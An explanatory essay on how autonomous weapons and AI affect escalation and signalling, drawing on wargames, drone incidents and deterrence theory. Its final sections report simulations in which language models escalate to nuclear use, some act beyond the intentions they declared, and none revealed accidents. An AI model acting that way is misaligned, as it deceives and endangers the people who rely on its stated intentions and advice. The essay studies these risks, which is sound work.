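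The model also assumes that a chain starts with a single error and that *m* stays constant. If one flash of sunlight misled ten drones with the same software, ten chains would begin at once, and the expected total at an *m* of 0.9 would be 100 instead of 10. *m* could also fall as the two sides ran out of weapons, or rise as the first deaths made them angrier.

### RAND's wargame

A wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives some idea of how people might behave in such an exchange. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the future scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to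 know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

They had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. RAND attributes the inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems.

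During the conflict, players also changed their weapons' autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. Such signals could make a crisis more dangerous even if the opponent understood them, because a player who shows resolve by letting weapons fire more freely also raises *m*. The next mistake is then likely to provoke more responses.

RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to defend an ally. Both could be true if people judge a commitment by other things besides the presence of crews, such as the number of weapons or the terms of a treaty. RAND still concluded that autonomous systems could affect how well the United States reassures its allies.

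RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. If B held its fire for an hour to show that it wanted to stop, an officer on A's side might recognise the gesture, but a program designed only to detect attacks would not. The mix of humans and machines on each side could therefore affect how an exchange develops, and RAND advises planners to assess the escalation risk of new weapons before anyone uses them in a conflict.

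RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. A single game cannot show how often machine speed would cause escalation, or whether crewed forces would have escalated as far from the same starting point. Its outcome also depends partly on the designers' assumptions about weapons that did not yet exist. War on the Rocks points out that when a wargame is run only once or twice, much of its value lies in how the players reach their decisions. By that standard, RAND's most useful evidence is that players used autonomy to show resolve and that human deaths changed their behaviour.

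Experts in a later tabletop game, which CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, had similar concerns. The United States and China plan to send large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines into the Pacific. The game's report urged Washington to lead in writing rules to help these machines avoid collisions and unwanted escalation, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

### Evidence that losing a machine encourages restraint

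The literature on flash wars has grown faster than the evidence for them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most new writing on AI and war focuses on risks and ethics more than on the advantages AI might bring in bargaining. Research on drones suggests that uncrewed weapons can make some crises easier to contain.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with what he calls comparative wargames, in which national security professionals played through a crisis after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. The aircraft was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment and historical cases supported the finding. He attributes the restraint to both calculation and emotion, since a drone is a smaller loss and leaves no dead crew to avenge.

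The comparison between games is an advantage over RAND's design because it isolates the effect of having a crew on board. But Lin-Greenberg's players decided for themselves how to respond. Software that returns fire after every attack would respond the same way to a lost drone as to a lost crew, unless its designers programmed it to distinguish between them. His results therefore suggest that *m* is low when people respond to the loss of a machine, but provide little evidence about automated responses. They also don't cover an error in which a drone kills people, as in Zaporizhzhia.

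The best-known real case occurred on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets that evening but called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said that his forces had also chosen not to fire on a crewed American aircraft nearby.

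This fits Lin-Greenberg's findings and shows how useful a pause can be. Trump had hours between the shootdown and the planned strikes, and he used them to weigh the likely deaths against the loss of a machine. If a system had already fired back at the Iranian missile battery, he would not have had that choice. Trump also had political reasons to avoid a war with Iran, so the case is not a clean test. The United States still retaliated, reportedly with a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

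The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is harder to interpret. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir the previous month. Over the next few days, both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan used 300 to 400 in a single night, and Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones. On 10 May, the two sides attacked each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

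Two nuclear powers exchanged hundreds of drones without starting a full-scale war, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the drones did not replace more dangerous attacks. Missile strikes came both before and after them, and the drone flights may have helped each side prepare for the next round by testing the other's air defences. The conflict does not support the flash-war argument either, because it escalated over days and nothing suggests that an error by an autonomous weapon drove it.

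### Whether cheap machines make first use more likely

A state may respond mildly to losing a drone, but it may also be quicker to send one. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, some experts argue that autonomous weapons avoid escalation because they put fewer soldiers at risk, while others expect them to make unintended escalation more likely.

Altmann and Sauer belong to the second camp. They argue that a state has more reason to attack first when it can do so without risking its soldiers, when its weapons are cheap enough to lose, and when a swarm can overwhelm defences from many directions. They expect the combination to favour whoever attacks first, though they don't think any of these conditions is new by itself. Their claim about runaway escalation applies only to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons.

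The two effects could cancel out. Suppose that with crewed aircraft, *m* is 0.8, so each incident leads to five engagements on average. If drones lower *m* to 0.6, the average falls to 2.5. But if governments then send drones on twice as many risky missions and have twice as many incidents, the expected total number of engagements is unchanged. Deaths could still fall, because more of the losses would be machines. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured both effects for autonomous weapons.

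The risk of escalation seems greater when the targets include parts of a nuclear force. Altmann and Sauer describe how swarms might attack missile launchers, or small but important equipment such as antennas and sensors. Even if the attacker had little confidence that this would disarm its opponent, the possibility could make a nuclear power nervous enough to treat an approaching swarm as the start of a disarming strike. It would then have far less reason for the restraint that Trump showed over a single surveillance drone.

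## How states signal when software acts for them

A government that sends drones towards a rival's coast may intend only a warning. The warning succeeds if the rival notices the drones, understands why they are there and changes its estimate of what the government will do next. According to James Johnson's article *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, deterrence requires the opponent to receive and understand both the threat and the assurance that goes with it.

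Software can come between the sender and the act, as when a drone's software determines when to fire, or between the act and the receiver, as when a program sorts radar tracks before any officer sees them.

### Why a signal has to cost something

Threats are hard to believe because governments can gain by bluffing. A government that would never fight for an island still benefits if its rival thinks it would, so it has reason to make the same threats as a government that would fight. To judge a signal, the rival has to ask how much more likely a government willing to fight would be to send it than one that is bluffing.

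Suppose state B thinks there is a 25% chance that state A would fight, which is odds of 1 to 3. A then sends crewed warships. If every government willing to fight would do this, but only one bluffer in ten would, B should multiply the odds by ten, to 10 to 3, or about 77%. If A sends drones instead, and nine bluffers in ten would do the same, B's estimate rises only from 25% to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an act that requires a large sacrifice is informative, since most bluffers won't make that sacrifice.

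In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it pays for something up front, such as mobilising troops, whether or not a war follows. It ties its hands when it does something that will harm it only if it later backs down. Fearon's main example is a public threat. Voters may punish a leader who makes one and then backs down, a penalty political scientists call audience costs.

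The two kinds of signal differ in when the state bears the loss and in whether that loss depends on what the state does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) combines these two features to get four kinds of signal. The table gives examples for autonomous weapons.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Moving a drone force to a disputed strait |
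| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | Announcing that the drones will fire on any ship that crosses a line |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Keeping a drone base beside the strait for years |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers part of the cost by carrying out the threat | Buying short-lived drones that are useful only in that strait |

In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Moving drones may therefore do little to make a threat believable, since an army that already owns them can move them at little cost.

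*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) argues that the expense of building a large autonomous force may show that a state intends to defend its broad interests. But the state pays most of that expense before any particular crisis begins, so it is poor evidence of whether the state will fight over a specific stake, such as one island.

Autonomous weapons look better suited to tying hands. A government that sets its boats to fire on any ship that crosses a line, and removes the override, can no longer call off the attack once a ship crosses. Announcing this publicly should add audience costs, the political penalty a leader faces for backing down from a public threat. These costs may be lower than usual, though, because a leader who quietly switched the boats off could blame a malfunction when they failed to fire.

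### Settings that a rival cannot see

In a game of chicken, a driver can prove he can't swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the car where the other driver can see it. But satellite photographs of A's boats show a rival the same hulls and guns whether or not the software needs an officer's approval to fire. Showing the rival the code would help it defeat the boats, and A might load a different version afterwards. Even an honest demonstration would quickly go out of date, because an operator can change a setting in seconds.

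This limits how well states can show resolve by changing a weapon's autonomy settings, as players did in RAND's wargame. Participants in the Estonia experiments could rely on intelligence reports, but most real opponents would have to infer the settings from how the weapons behave. If A's boats fired at a decoy faster than any person could have approved the shot, B could conclude that they were on automatic. But B would have had to provoke an attack to learn this, and A could have changed the setting by the next day. Wreckage can also provide evidence, as it did in Ukraine, but only after an attack.

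Hidden settings also make it harder to reassure a rival. A government that switches off automatic fire to calm a crisis cannot easily prove it has done so, and a cautious rival will plan as if the weapons were still on automatic. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, draws on Johnson's work to warn that opponents may assume the worst about AI systems in nuclear forces because the systems are opaque and hard to verify. They may assume, for example, that the systems are choosing targets for a pre-emptive strike.

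Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that governments need to decide how to divide military work between people and machines, and to tell allies and adversaries their decision. This could prevent some honest misunderstandings. Without inspections or advance notice to back it up, such a statement would do less to remove suspicion, because a state with something to hide would say the same thing.

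### Whether machines show less resolve

States have often shown resolve by putting their own people in danger. A tripwire force is a small body of troops near a threatened border. It could not win a battle, but an attacker would have to kill its soldiers, which would put their government under great pressure to fight. Sterbenz and Trager point out that such a force combines Fearon's two mechanisms, since the state pays to keep the troops there and the prospect of their deaths makes it harder to stay out of a war.

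Drones make a poor tripwire. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that wargame players who had lost a drone showed restraint, and an attacker who expects that restraint has less reason to fear the consequences of destroying a garrison of machines.

The political scientist Amy Zegart disputes the assumption that a signal has to be expensive. In a 2014 essay for the Hoover Institution, she suggested that cheap signals from armed drones might coerce opponents better than "boots on the ground". Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, gives three reasons: drones can keep up a long campaign, make precise punishment more certain, and change the relative costs of war. An opponent threatened with a ground war may hope that mounting casualties will turn the other country's public against the war. That hope is weaker against a state that can keep drones overhead for years without losing a pilot.

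Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. This supports her doubts about the theory, but a survey of officers' opinions cannot show that a real government gave in to a threat because drones backed it.

Sterbenz and Trager explain why cheap force might be credible against some opponents and not others. Let *p* be a state's chance of winning a war, *v* the value of what it would win and *c* the cost of fighting. The state is willing to fight if

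*pv* − *c* > 0.

Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 10, so its expected gain from fighting is 6 before costs. If war costs 8, the state would lose 2 on balance, and a threat to fight would be a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 2, it would gain 4 and would fight. A weak opponent that understands this has reason to take even a cheap deployment seriously. If the opponent can bomb the state's cities, war still costs 8 however cheap the drones are, and the threat remains a bluff. Sterbenz and Trager expect that states will still need tripwires and other expensive signals against such an opponent.

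They also foresee a drawback for the stronger side. Once cheap weapons are available, tripwires may look far too expensive for a minor dispute, and leaders may stake their reputations on a threat instead. Backing down then becomes harder, so war could become more likely in some cases. Their analysis assumes that only the state making the threat has autonomous weapons. If the target has them too, it may be able to raise the cost of war again.

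Another weakness of drones is assurance, or convincing targets that they will be spared if they comply. Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto studied armed drones in counterterrorism and concluded that they are poor instruments of coercion, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). Drones can inflict heavy losses, but they make it harder to communicate clear, credible threats and promises of restraint. A militant who knows that a drone may be watching at any hour has little reason to think that surrendering will make him safe. Grieco and Hutto differ from Zegart partly because they judge coercion by more than the harm a drone can do. Neither study concerns weapons that select their own targets, but if the software might also misidentify someone who has complied, a promise of restraint would be even harder to believe.

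### Error or policy: the drones over Poland

During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, a large group of Russian drones crossed into Poland. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reported that Prime Minister Donald Tusk put the number at 21 and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Debris suggested that the drones were Gerberas, a cheap type that can serve as a decoy or carry explosives. They flew programmed routes and nothing suggests that they selected targets, so they were not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. The case is still useful because governments had to decide whether the drones' flight paths reflected an order or a fault.

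After drones entered Poland, Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no attacks on Polish territory, put the drones' maximum range at 700 kilometres and offered to consult its Polish counterpart, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre. Clingendael (2025) noted that the Kremlin said nobody had shown the drones were Russian. The head of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming. The foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion deliberate, while President Trump said it could have been a mistake.

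A week later, CNN interviewed a dozen senior American and Western officials and found no consensus. One American officer put the odds of a deliberate incursion at "50-50", according to Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand, in *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*. Almost every piece of evidence had two explanations:

- Many of the drones were unarmed, which would suit a probe of Polish defences that avoided casualties. But Russia also sends many unarmed decoys in its ordinary attacks on Ukraine.
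- One Western official said the flight pattern suggested that the drones had lost their satellite signal and were trying to regain it, as jamming would cause. A Ukrainian official had never seen drones stray so far in more than three years of war.
- Belarus had warned Poland that stray drones were coming. This could have been an honest warning or part of a cover story.

The most disputed clue to intent was the number of drones. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the BBC that guidance faults were an easier explanation for earlier incursions, which involved one drone or very few (BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?*). That argument is strong if each drone goes astray independently. However, officials told CNN that Russia often programs its drones in bulk, so 20 that met the same jamming might all respond alike. If so, 20 stray drones are not much better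 evidence of intent than one.

Polish prosecutors later established more about the drones' flights than about their purpose. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (October 2026) reported that investigators had found more than 30 drones at 27 places, one of them 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border. They traced the launches to mobile platforms in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied territory. Only a few of the drones had crossed Belarus, although Tusk had first said most came from there.

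Most of the drones were unarmed, but a Polish general had said the previous November that some carried explosives, contrary to early reports (UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat*). Others contained SIM cards from Polish mobile operators. The cards may indicate preparation for flights over Poland, but they do not prove it, because Polish SIM cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks.

The prosecutors closed the case because they could not identify who had ordered and directed the flights. Their answer to whether Russia acted on purpose is classified. Unnamed sources told Rzeczpospolita that investigators lean towards the view that the flights were a deliberate operation to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. This is the best public indication of intent so far, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind it.

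The first reports were also wrong about what wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. A news photograph's caption attributed the damage to a falling Russian drone, but Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that a Sidewinder missile from a NATO F-35 hit the house. Nobody was hurt. In a faster crisis, a government that mistook the damage for a Russian strike could have retaliated against Russia for damage caused by its own side's missile.

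NATO responded without settling whether the incursion was deliberate. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it reckless either way, and the alliance started a new air-defence mission on its eastern flank. The mission made sense because better defences are useful against both stray drones and deliberate probes. A retaliatory strike would have been much harder to justify if the drones had strayed by accident.

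A year later, Tusk warned Poland's parliament that Russia planned to send drones or missiles into NATO territory and call the incidents "accidental", to weaken the alliance's willingness to respond together. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed such accusations as contrived, according to NPR's *Poland's prime minister warns of Russian 'accidental' attacks on Ukraine's allies* (2026). Tusk cited intelligence from NATO, Ukraine and American agencies without publishing it. Even if he was mistaken about the plan, the incentive he described is real. When machines often go astray, a state can probe its rival and plausibly blame a fault, which makes the same excuse less believable from a state that is telling the truth.

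A government that admits a machine's error may not calm its rival either. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving when an AI-directed system causes an accident than when a person does, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding, because his players had lost a machine, whereas these experts were reacting to harm a machine had caused.

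### When a machine misses a signal meant to calm

States often signal restraint through small acts, such as turning a patrol back early or not responding to a provocation. RAND warns that machines may miss these signals. This risk matters most where software filters what officers see. If a program records a patrol's early return only as a change of course, officers who could have recognized the restraint won't know that the patrol turned back early.

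Participants in a CSIS experiment wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to a crisis to see what their rival was doing, but feared that the rival's automated warning system might wrongly classify these as preparations to attack. They thought direct contact between leaders would reduce this risk.

CSIS argues that a program trained on past cases would probably not predict war just because more aircraft had arrived, since surveillance deployments are common and wars are rare. The same low base rate that makes most alarms about rare attacks false should also keep the program's estimate of war low. This argument is reasonable for a program that outputs a probability, but it is less reassuring if designers who fear missing an attack set a low threshold for raising the alarm. The program could also miss the exceptional deployment that does precede a war, because it gives so much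 weight to how rare war is.

### An experiment on knowing a rival's AI

The CSIS experiment in *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes a crisis more dangerous. In two games in early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised an invented country called Green State, whose treaty ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike.

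The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and the other learned that this was unknown. Everything else was the same. Without the players' knowledge, Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds.

| Round | What Purple did | How the groups compared |
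| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Started a crisis with Green's ally | No significant difference in strategy or in the average severity of responses |
| 2 | Fired missiles at the ally's airfield and naval base, also killing four Green advisers | No significant difference in how players rated the nuclear risk |
| 3 | Attacked across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and airfields | No significant difference in rated nuclear risk, but the uninformed group chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses |

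In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, and nobody relied on a single type. The uninformed group sought more diplomatic contact to reduce its uncertainty about Purple's AI. It also seemed more inclined to probe. About 60% of its choices were at the third of six severity levels, compared with 36% in the informed group. The informed group chose the mildest options more often, and its players expected Purple's AI to notice a weak signal.

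When the players chose which part of Purple's military network to attack, the two groups again did not differ significantly, but they gave different reasons. Some informed players favoured the systems that support decisions, to slow Purple down and give its leaders time to think. Uninformed players preferred to hit weapons, partly because Purple could see such a strike and understand it as a show of resolve.

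By the third round, the uninformed group had moved from seeking contact to what its members called "escalating to de-escalate". They hoped a stronger conventional strike would make up for what they did not know. The informed group chose limited strikes and tried to signal to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms that a way out remained. If the difference is real, hidden software did little harm while the players could still talk but became dangerous once fighting began.

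The null results are weak evidence that AI makes no difference. If the 29 players were split into groups of 14 and 15, and seven of the 14 chose a certain response, about 13 or 14 of the 15 would have to choose it for the difference to be statistically significant under the usual tests. If the true difference were 20 percentage points, an experiment of this size would miss it about four times in five. The players also talked in their groups, so one persuasive person could influence several answers, and the experiment provides less independent information than 29 separate interviews would.

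The third-round result also calls for caution, because CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time. The players' explanations make the result more plausible than the statistical difference alone would, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

CSIS goes too far when it treats the first-round result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, and they differed only in what they knew about it. Testing that view would require a third group facing a rival without AI. CSIS recommends adding such groups in future, along with more players from outside the United States.

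### Two meanings of deterrence

Even a visible and expensive signal can fail if the receiver understands deterrence differently. Zatsepina examines this problem for AI in nuclear decisions, using Russia as her case. In Western theory, a state deters by threatening to respond if its opponent acts. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "holding back" and includes active steps to restrain an opponent before it acts. It covers military and non-military measures in peace and war, from diplomatic signals to limited nuclear use. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western states tend to prefer clear limits.

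Suppose NATO moves bombers to a forward base to show that it would answer an attack. In Western deterrence thinking, this is a conditional threat, and NATO need not act further if Russia holds back. A Russian analyst who thinks of deterrence as active restraint might label the movement as the first step in a campaign against Russia. If developers trained a warning program on many such labels, it could rate the next deployment as hostile. A Western program could similarly misclassify a limited Russian strike, meant to stop a conflict from growing, as the start of a full-scale attack. Because each program would be working as its designers intended, the resulting escalation would be inadvertent.

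This example is hypothetical. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, based on Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and other scholars' work, and she makes no claim about AI systems that Russia has fielded in its nuclear forces. Russian defence ministry experts wrote in 2021 that AI should help analyse the situation while officials keep the final decision. An official could then question a program's interpretation, but might see no reason to if they shared the assumptions built into it.

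People already misread each other's doctrines without AI. American leaders, for example, could misread a Chinese warning strike. Zatsepina expects AI to make such errors worse because officers under time pressure may treat a machine's recommendation as objective, especially if it fits what they already believe. Other scholars she cites think AI could help leaders understand a rival's motives and red lines, but she replies that AI's stabilising uses depend on transparency, common protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals lack.

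That reply is stronger for shared systems than for private ones. A government can build a program that interprets each move under both ideas of deterrence and shows officers where the results differ, without needing its rival's trust. But the program needs an accurate account of the rival's thinking, and experts disagree about what that thinking is. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, argue that Western analysts wrongly believe Russia plans to exploit America's shortage of low-yield nuclear weapons. If they are right, a program trained on those analysts' assessments would make the same mistake.

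## What happens when language models make the escalation decision

Zatsepina's hypothetical programs label a rival's moves and leave the response to an officer. Since 2024, researchers have also tested what happens when software chooses the response. In these experiments, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plays a government in a simulated crisis. In the most detailed of them, the model has to predict its opponent's next move, announce its intentions and then act. Researchers can then check whether its predictions were correct and whether it did what it announced.

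These experiments with language models in games are poor evidence of how a drone's targeting software would behave, because that software classifies images and does not weigh threats or reputations. The experiments are more relevant to the advisory programs that armed forces have begun to use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

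### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries over 14 days. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, even without provocation, and built up their forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% or less of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

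*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a confrontation near Taiwan. The experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president. In the second of two rounds, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams. The models' choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of the 21 possible actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

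The models were sometimes more restrained than the experts, and were more likely to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon handle targeting. Whether the briefing described the weapon as accurate or inaccurate had no detectable effect on the choices of the experts or any model, but China's posture after the misfire did affect them.

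The simulated teams also rarely argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change what a team did. A government that used such a model to predict a foreign leader's decisions might therefore get much the same forecast whoever the leader was.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games between newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader who took risks. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

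Three of the seven scenarios had only a general limit of 40 turns: a test of alliance leadership and two contests between a rising and a declining power. The other four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns: a race for minerals, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime and a military standoff.

On each turn, a model chose from 30 actions adapted from nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". It received a description of each action but not the score in the table.

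| Kind of action | Number of options | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concessions, up to complete surrender | 8 | −95 to −5 |
| Return to positions before the crisis | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 1 | 450 |
| Wider nuclear attacks and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
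| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 |

Each turn, the model assessed the situation and both sides' credibility, forecast the opponent's next action, then declared an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the declared one. Both sides moved at once, and territory shifted towards whichever side had acted higher on the escalation ladder. Once the fighting reached nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push an action up by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

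The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played itself. An action was treated as matching the stated intention if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Actions that matched stated intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points | 75% |
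| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points | 50% |

The size of the forecast errors is hard to interpret because the rungs of the escalation ladder are unevenly spaced. An error of 85 points could be the difference between a diplomatic protest and a deep air strike, or it could be less than the gap between two nuclear options. The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression from its opponents, and Gemini tended to expect too much.

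Claude's actions matched its declared intentions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had declared 70% of the time. Its opponents did not adapt, even though their record of recent turns showed this pattern.

At least one side reached or passed the score of a tactical nuclear strike in 95% of games. Two of the rungs above that score are threats, so actual nuclear use may have been less common. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

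### Did nuclear threats work?

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at or above the tactical threshold. Payne's appendix gives a lower figure for the second group, 4 of 28 cases, or 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%, so the tournament cannot show that using nuclear weapons worked less well than threatening to use them.

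These results mostly measure compellence, because they count how often an opponent backed down from something it was already doing. Payne presents them as failures of deterrence, but successful deterrence would appear as attacks that never happened. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that human governments also tend to resist nuclear blackmail, so a low rate of retreat does not by itself distinguish the models from people. Payne gives no rate for responses to conventional attacks, which would help show whether nuclear weapons made any difference.

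It is also unclear when opponents learned of a signal. In one passage, Payne says an opponent had to weigh a signal before seeing what the other side did. In another, he says each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted. If the second description is right, a signal could build a reputation but could not warn of the action it announced, and the game would be a poor test of whether a clear warning can prevent an attack.

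### How restraint invited attack

GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline. Over the whole tournament, it made 241 conditional threats to Claude's 34, and often did not act on them. In one alliance game, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons and warned of "appropriate measures". In its private reasoning on that turn, Claude described this as "the decisive moment to break their resolve", and it went on to win.

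Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had earned credibility for passivity, meaning that opponents attacked because they trusted it to hold back. As evidence, he notes that opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 51% of the time, more than for any other model. But that figure combines all its games. In games without a deadline it was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%, and it rose to 67% in games with a deadline, when GPT-5.2 began to carry out its threats. The opponents' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that they had learned to treat its threats as bluffs and so expected it to hold back.

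The scoring also penalised GPT-5.2's restraint. Territory went to the side that took the higher action, so GPT-5.2 would have lost ground even to an opponent that had inferred nothing about how it tended to behave. The rules did not force either side to escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

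GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline. In the regime-survival scenario, it threatened Gemini with nuclear weapons on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini noted the mismatch and forecast another conventional attack. On turn 19, with one turn left, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated them to strategic nuclear war. Gemini's error was much like those image classifiers make on unfamiliar targets. It had based its forecast on how GPT-5.2 behaved when the deadline was further away, and that behaviour changed as the deadline approached.

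Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider revealing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. By contrast, after Russian drones entered Poland, officials debated whether a fault was to blame.

### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, designed their benchmark to measure how much models' decisions depend on prompt wording and chance, which a tournament of 21 games is too small to show. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and raising the option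 of a nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

Each escalation scenario offered five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The table shows the share of answers for three of these choices, and how often a model gave the same answer all five times.

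| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
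| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

Overall, the five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows random variation, so some disagreement was inevitable. A military system might use a setting that allows less. Consistency would not make the advice safe, though, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

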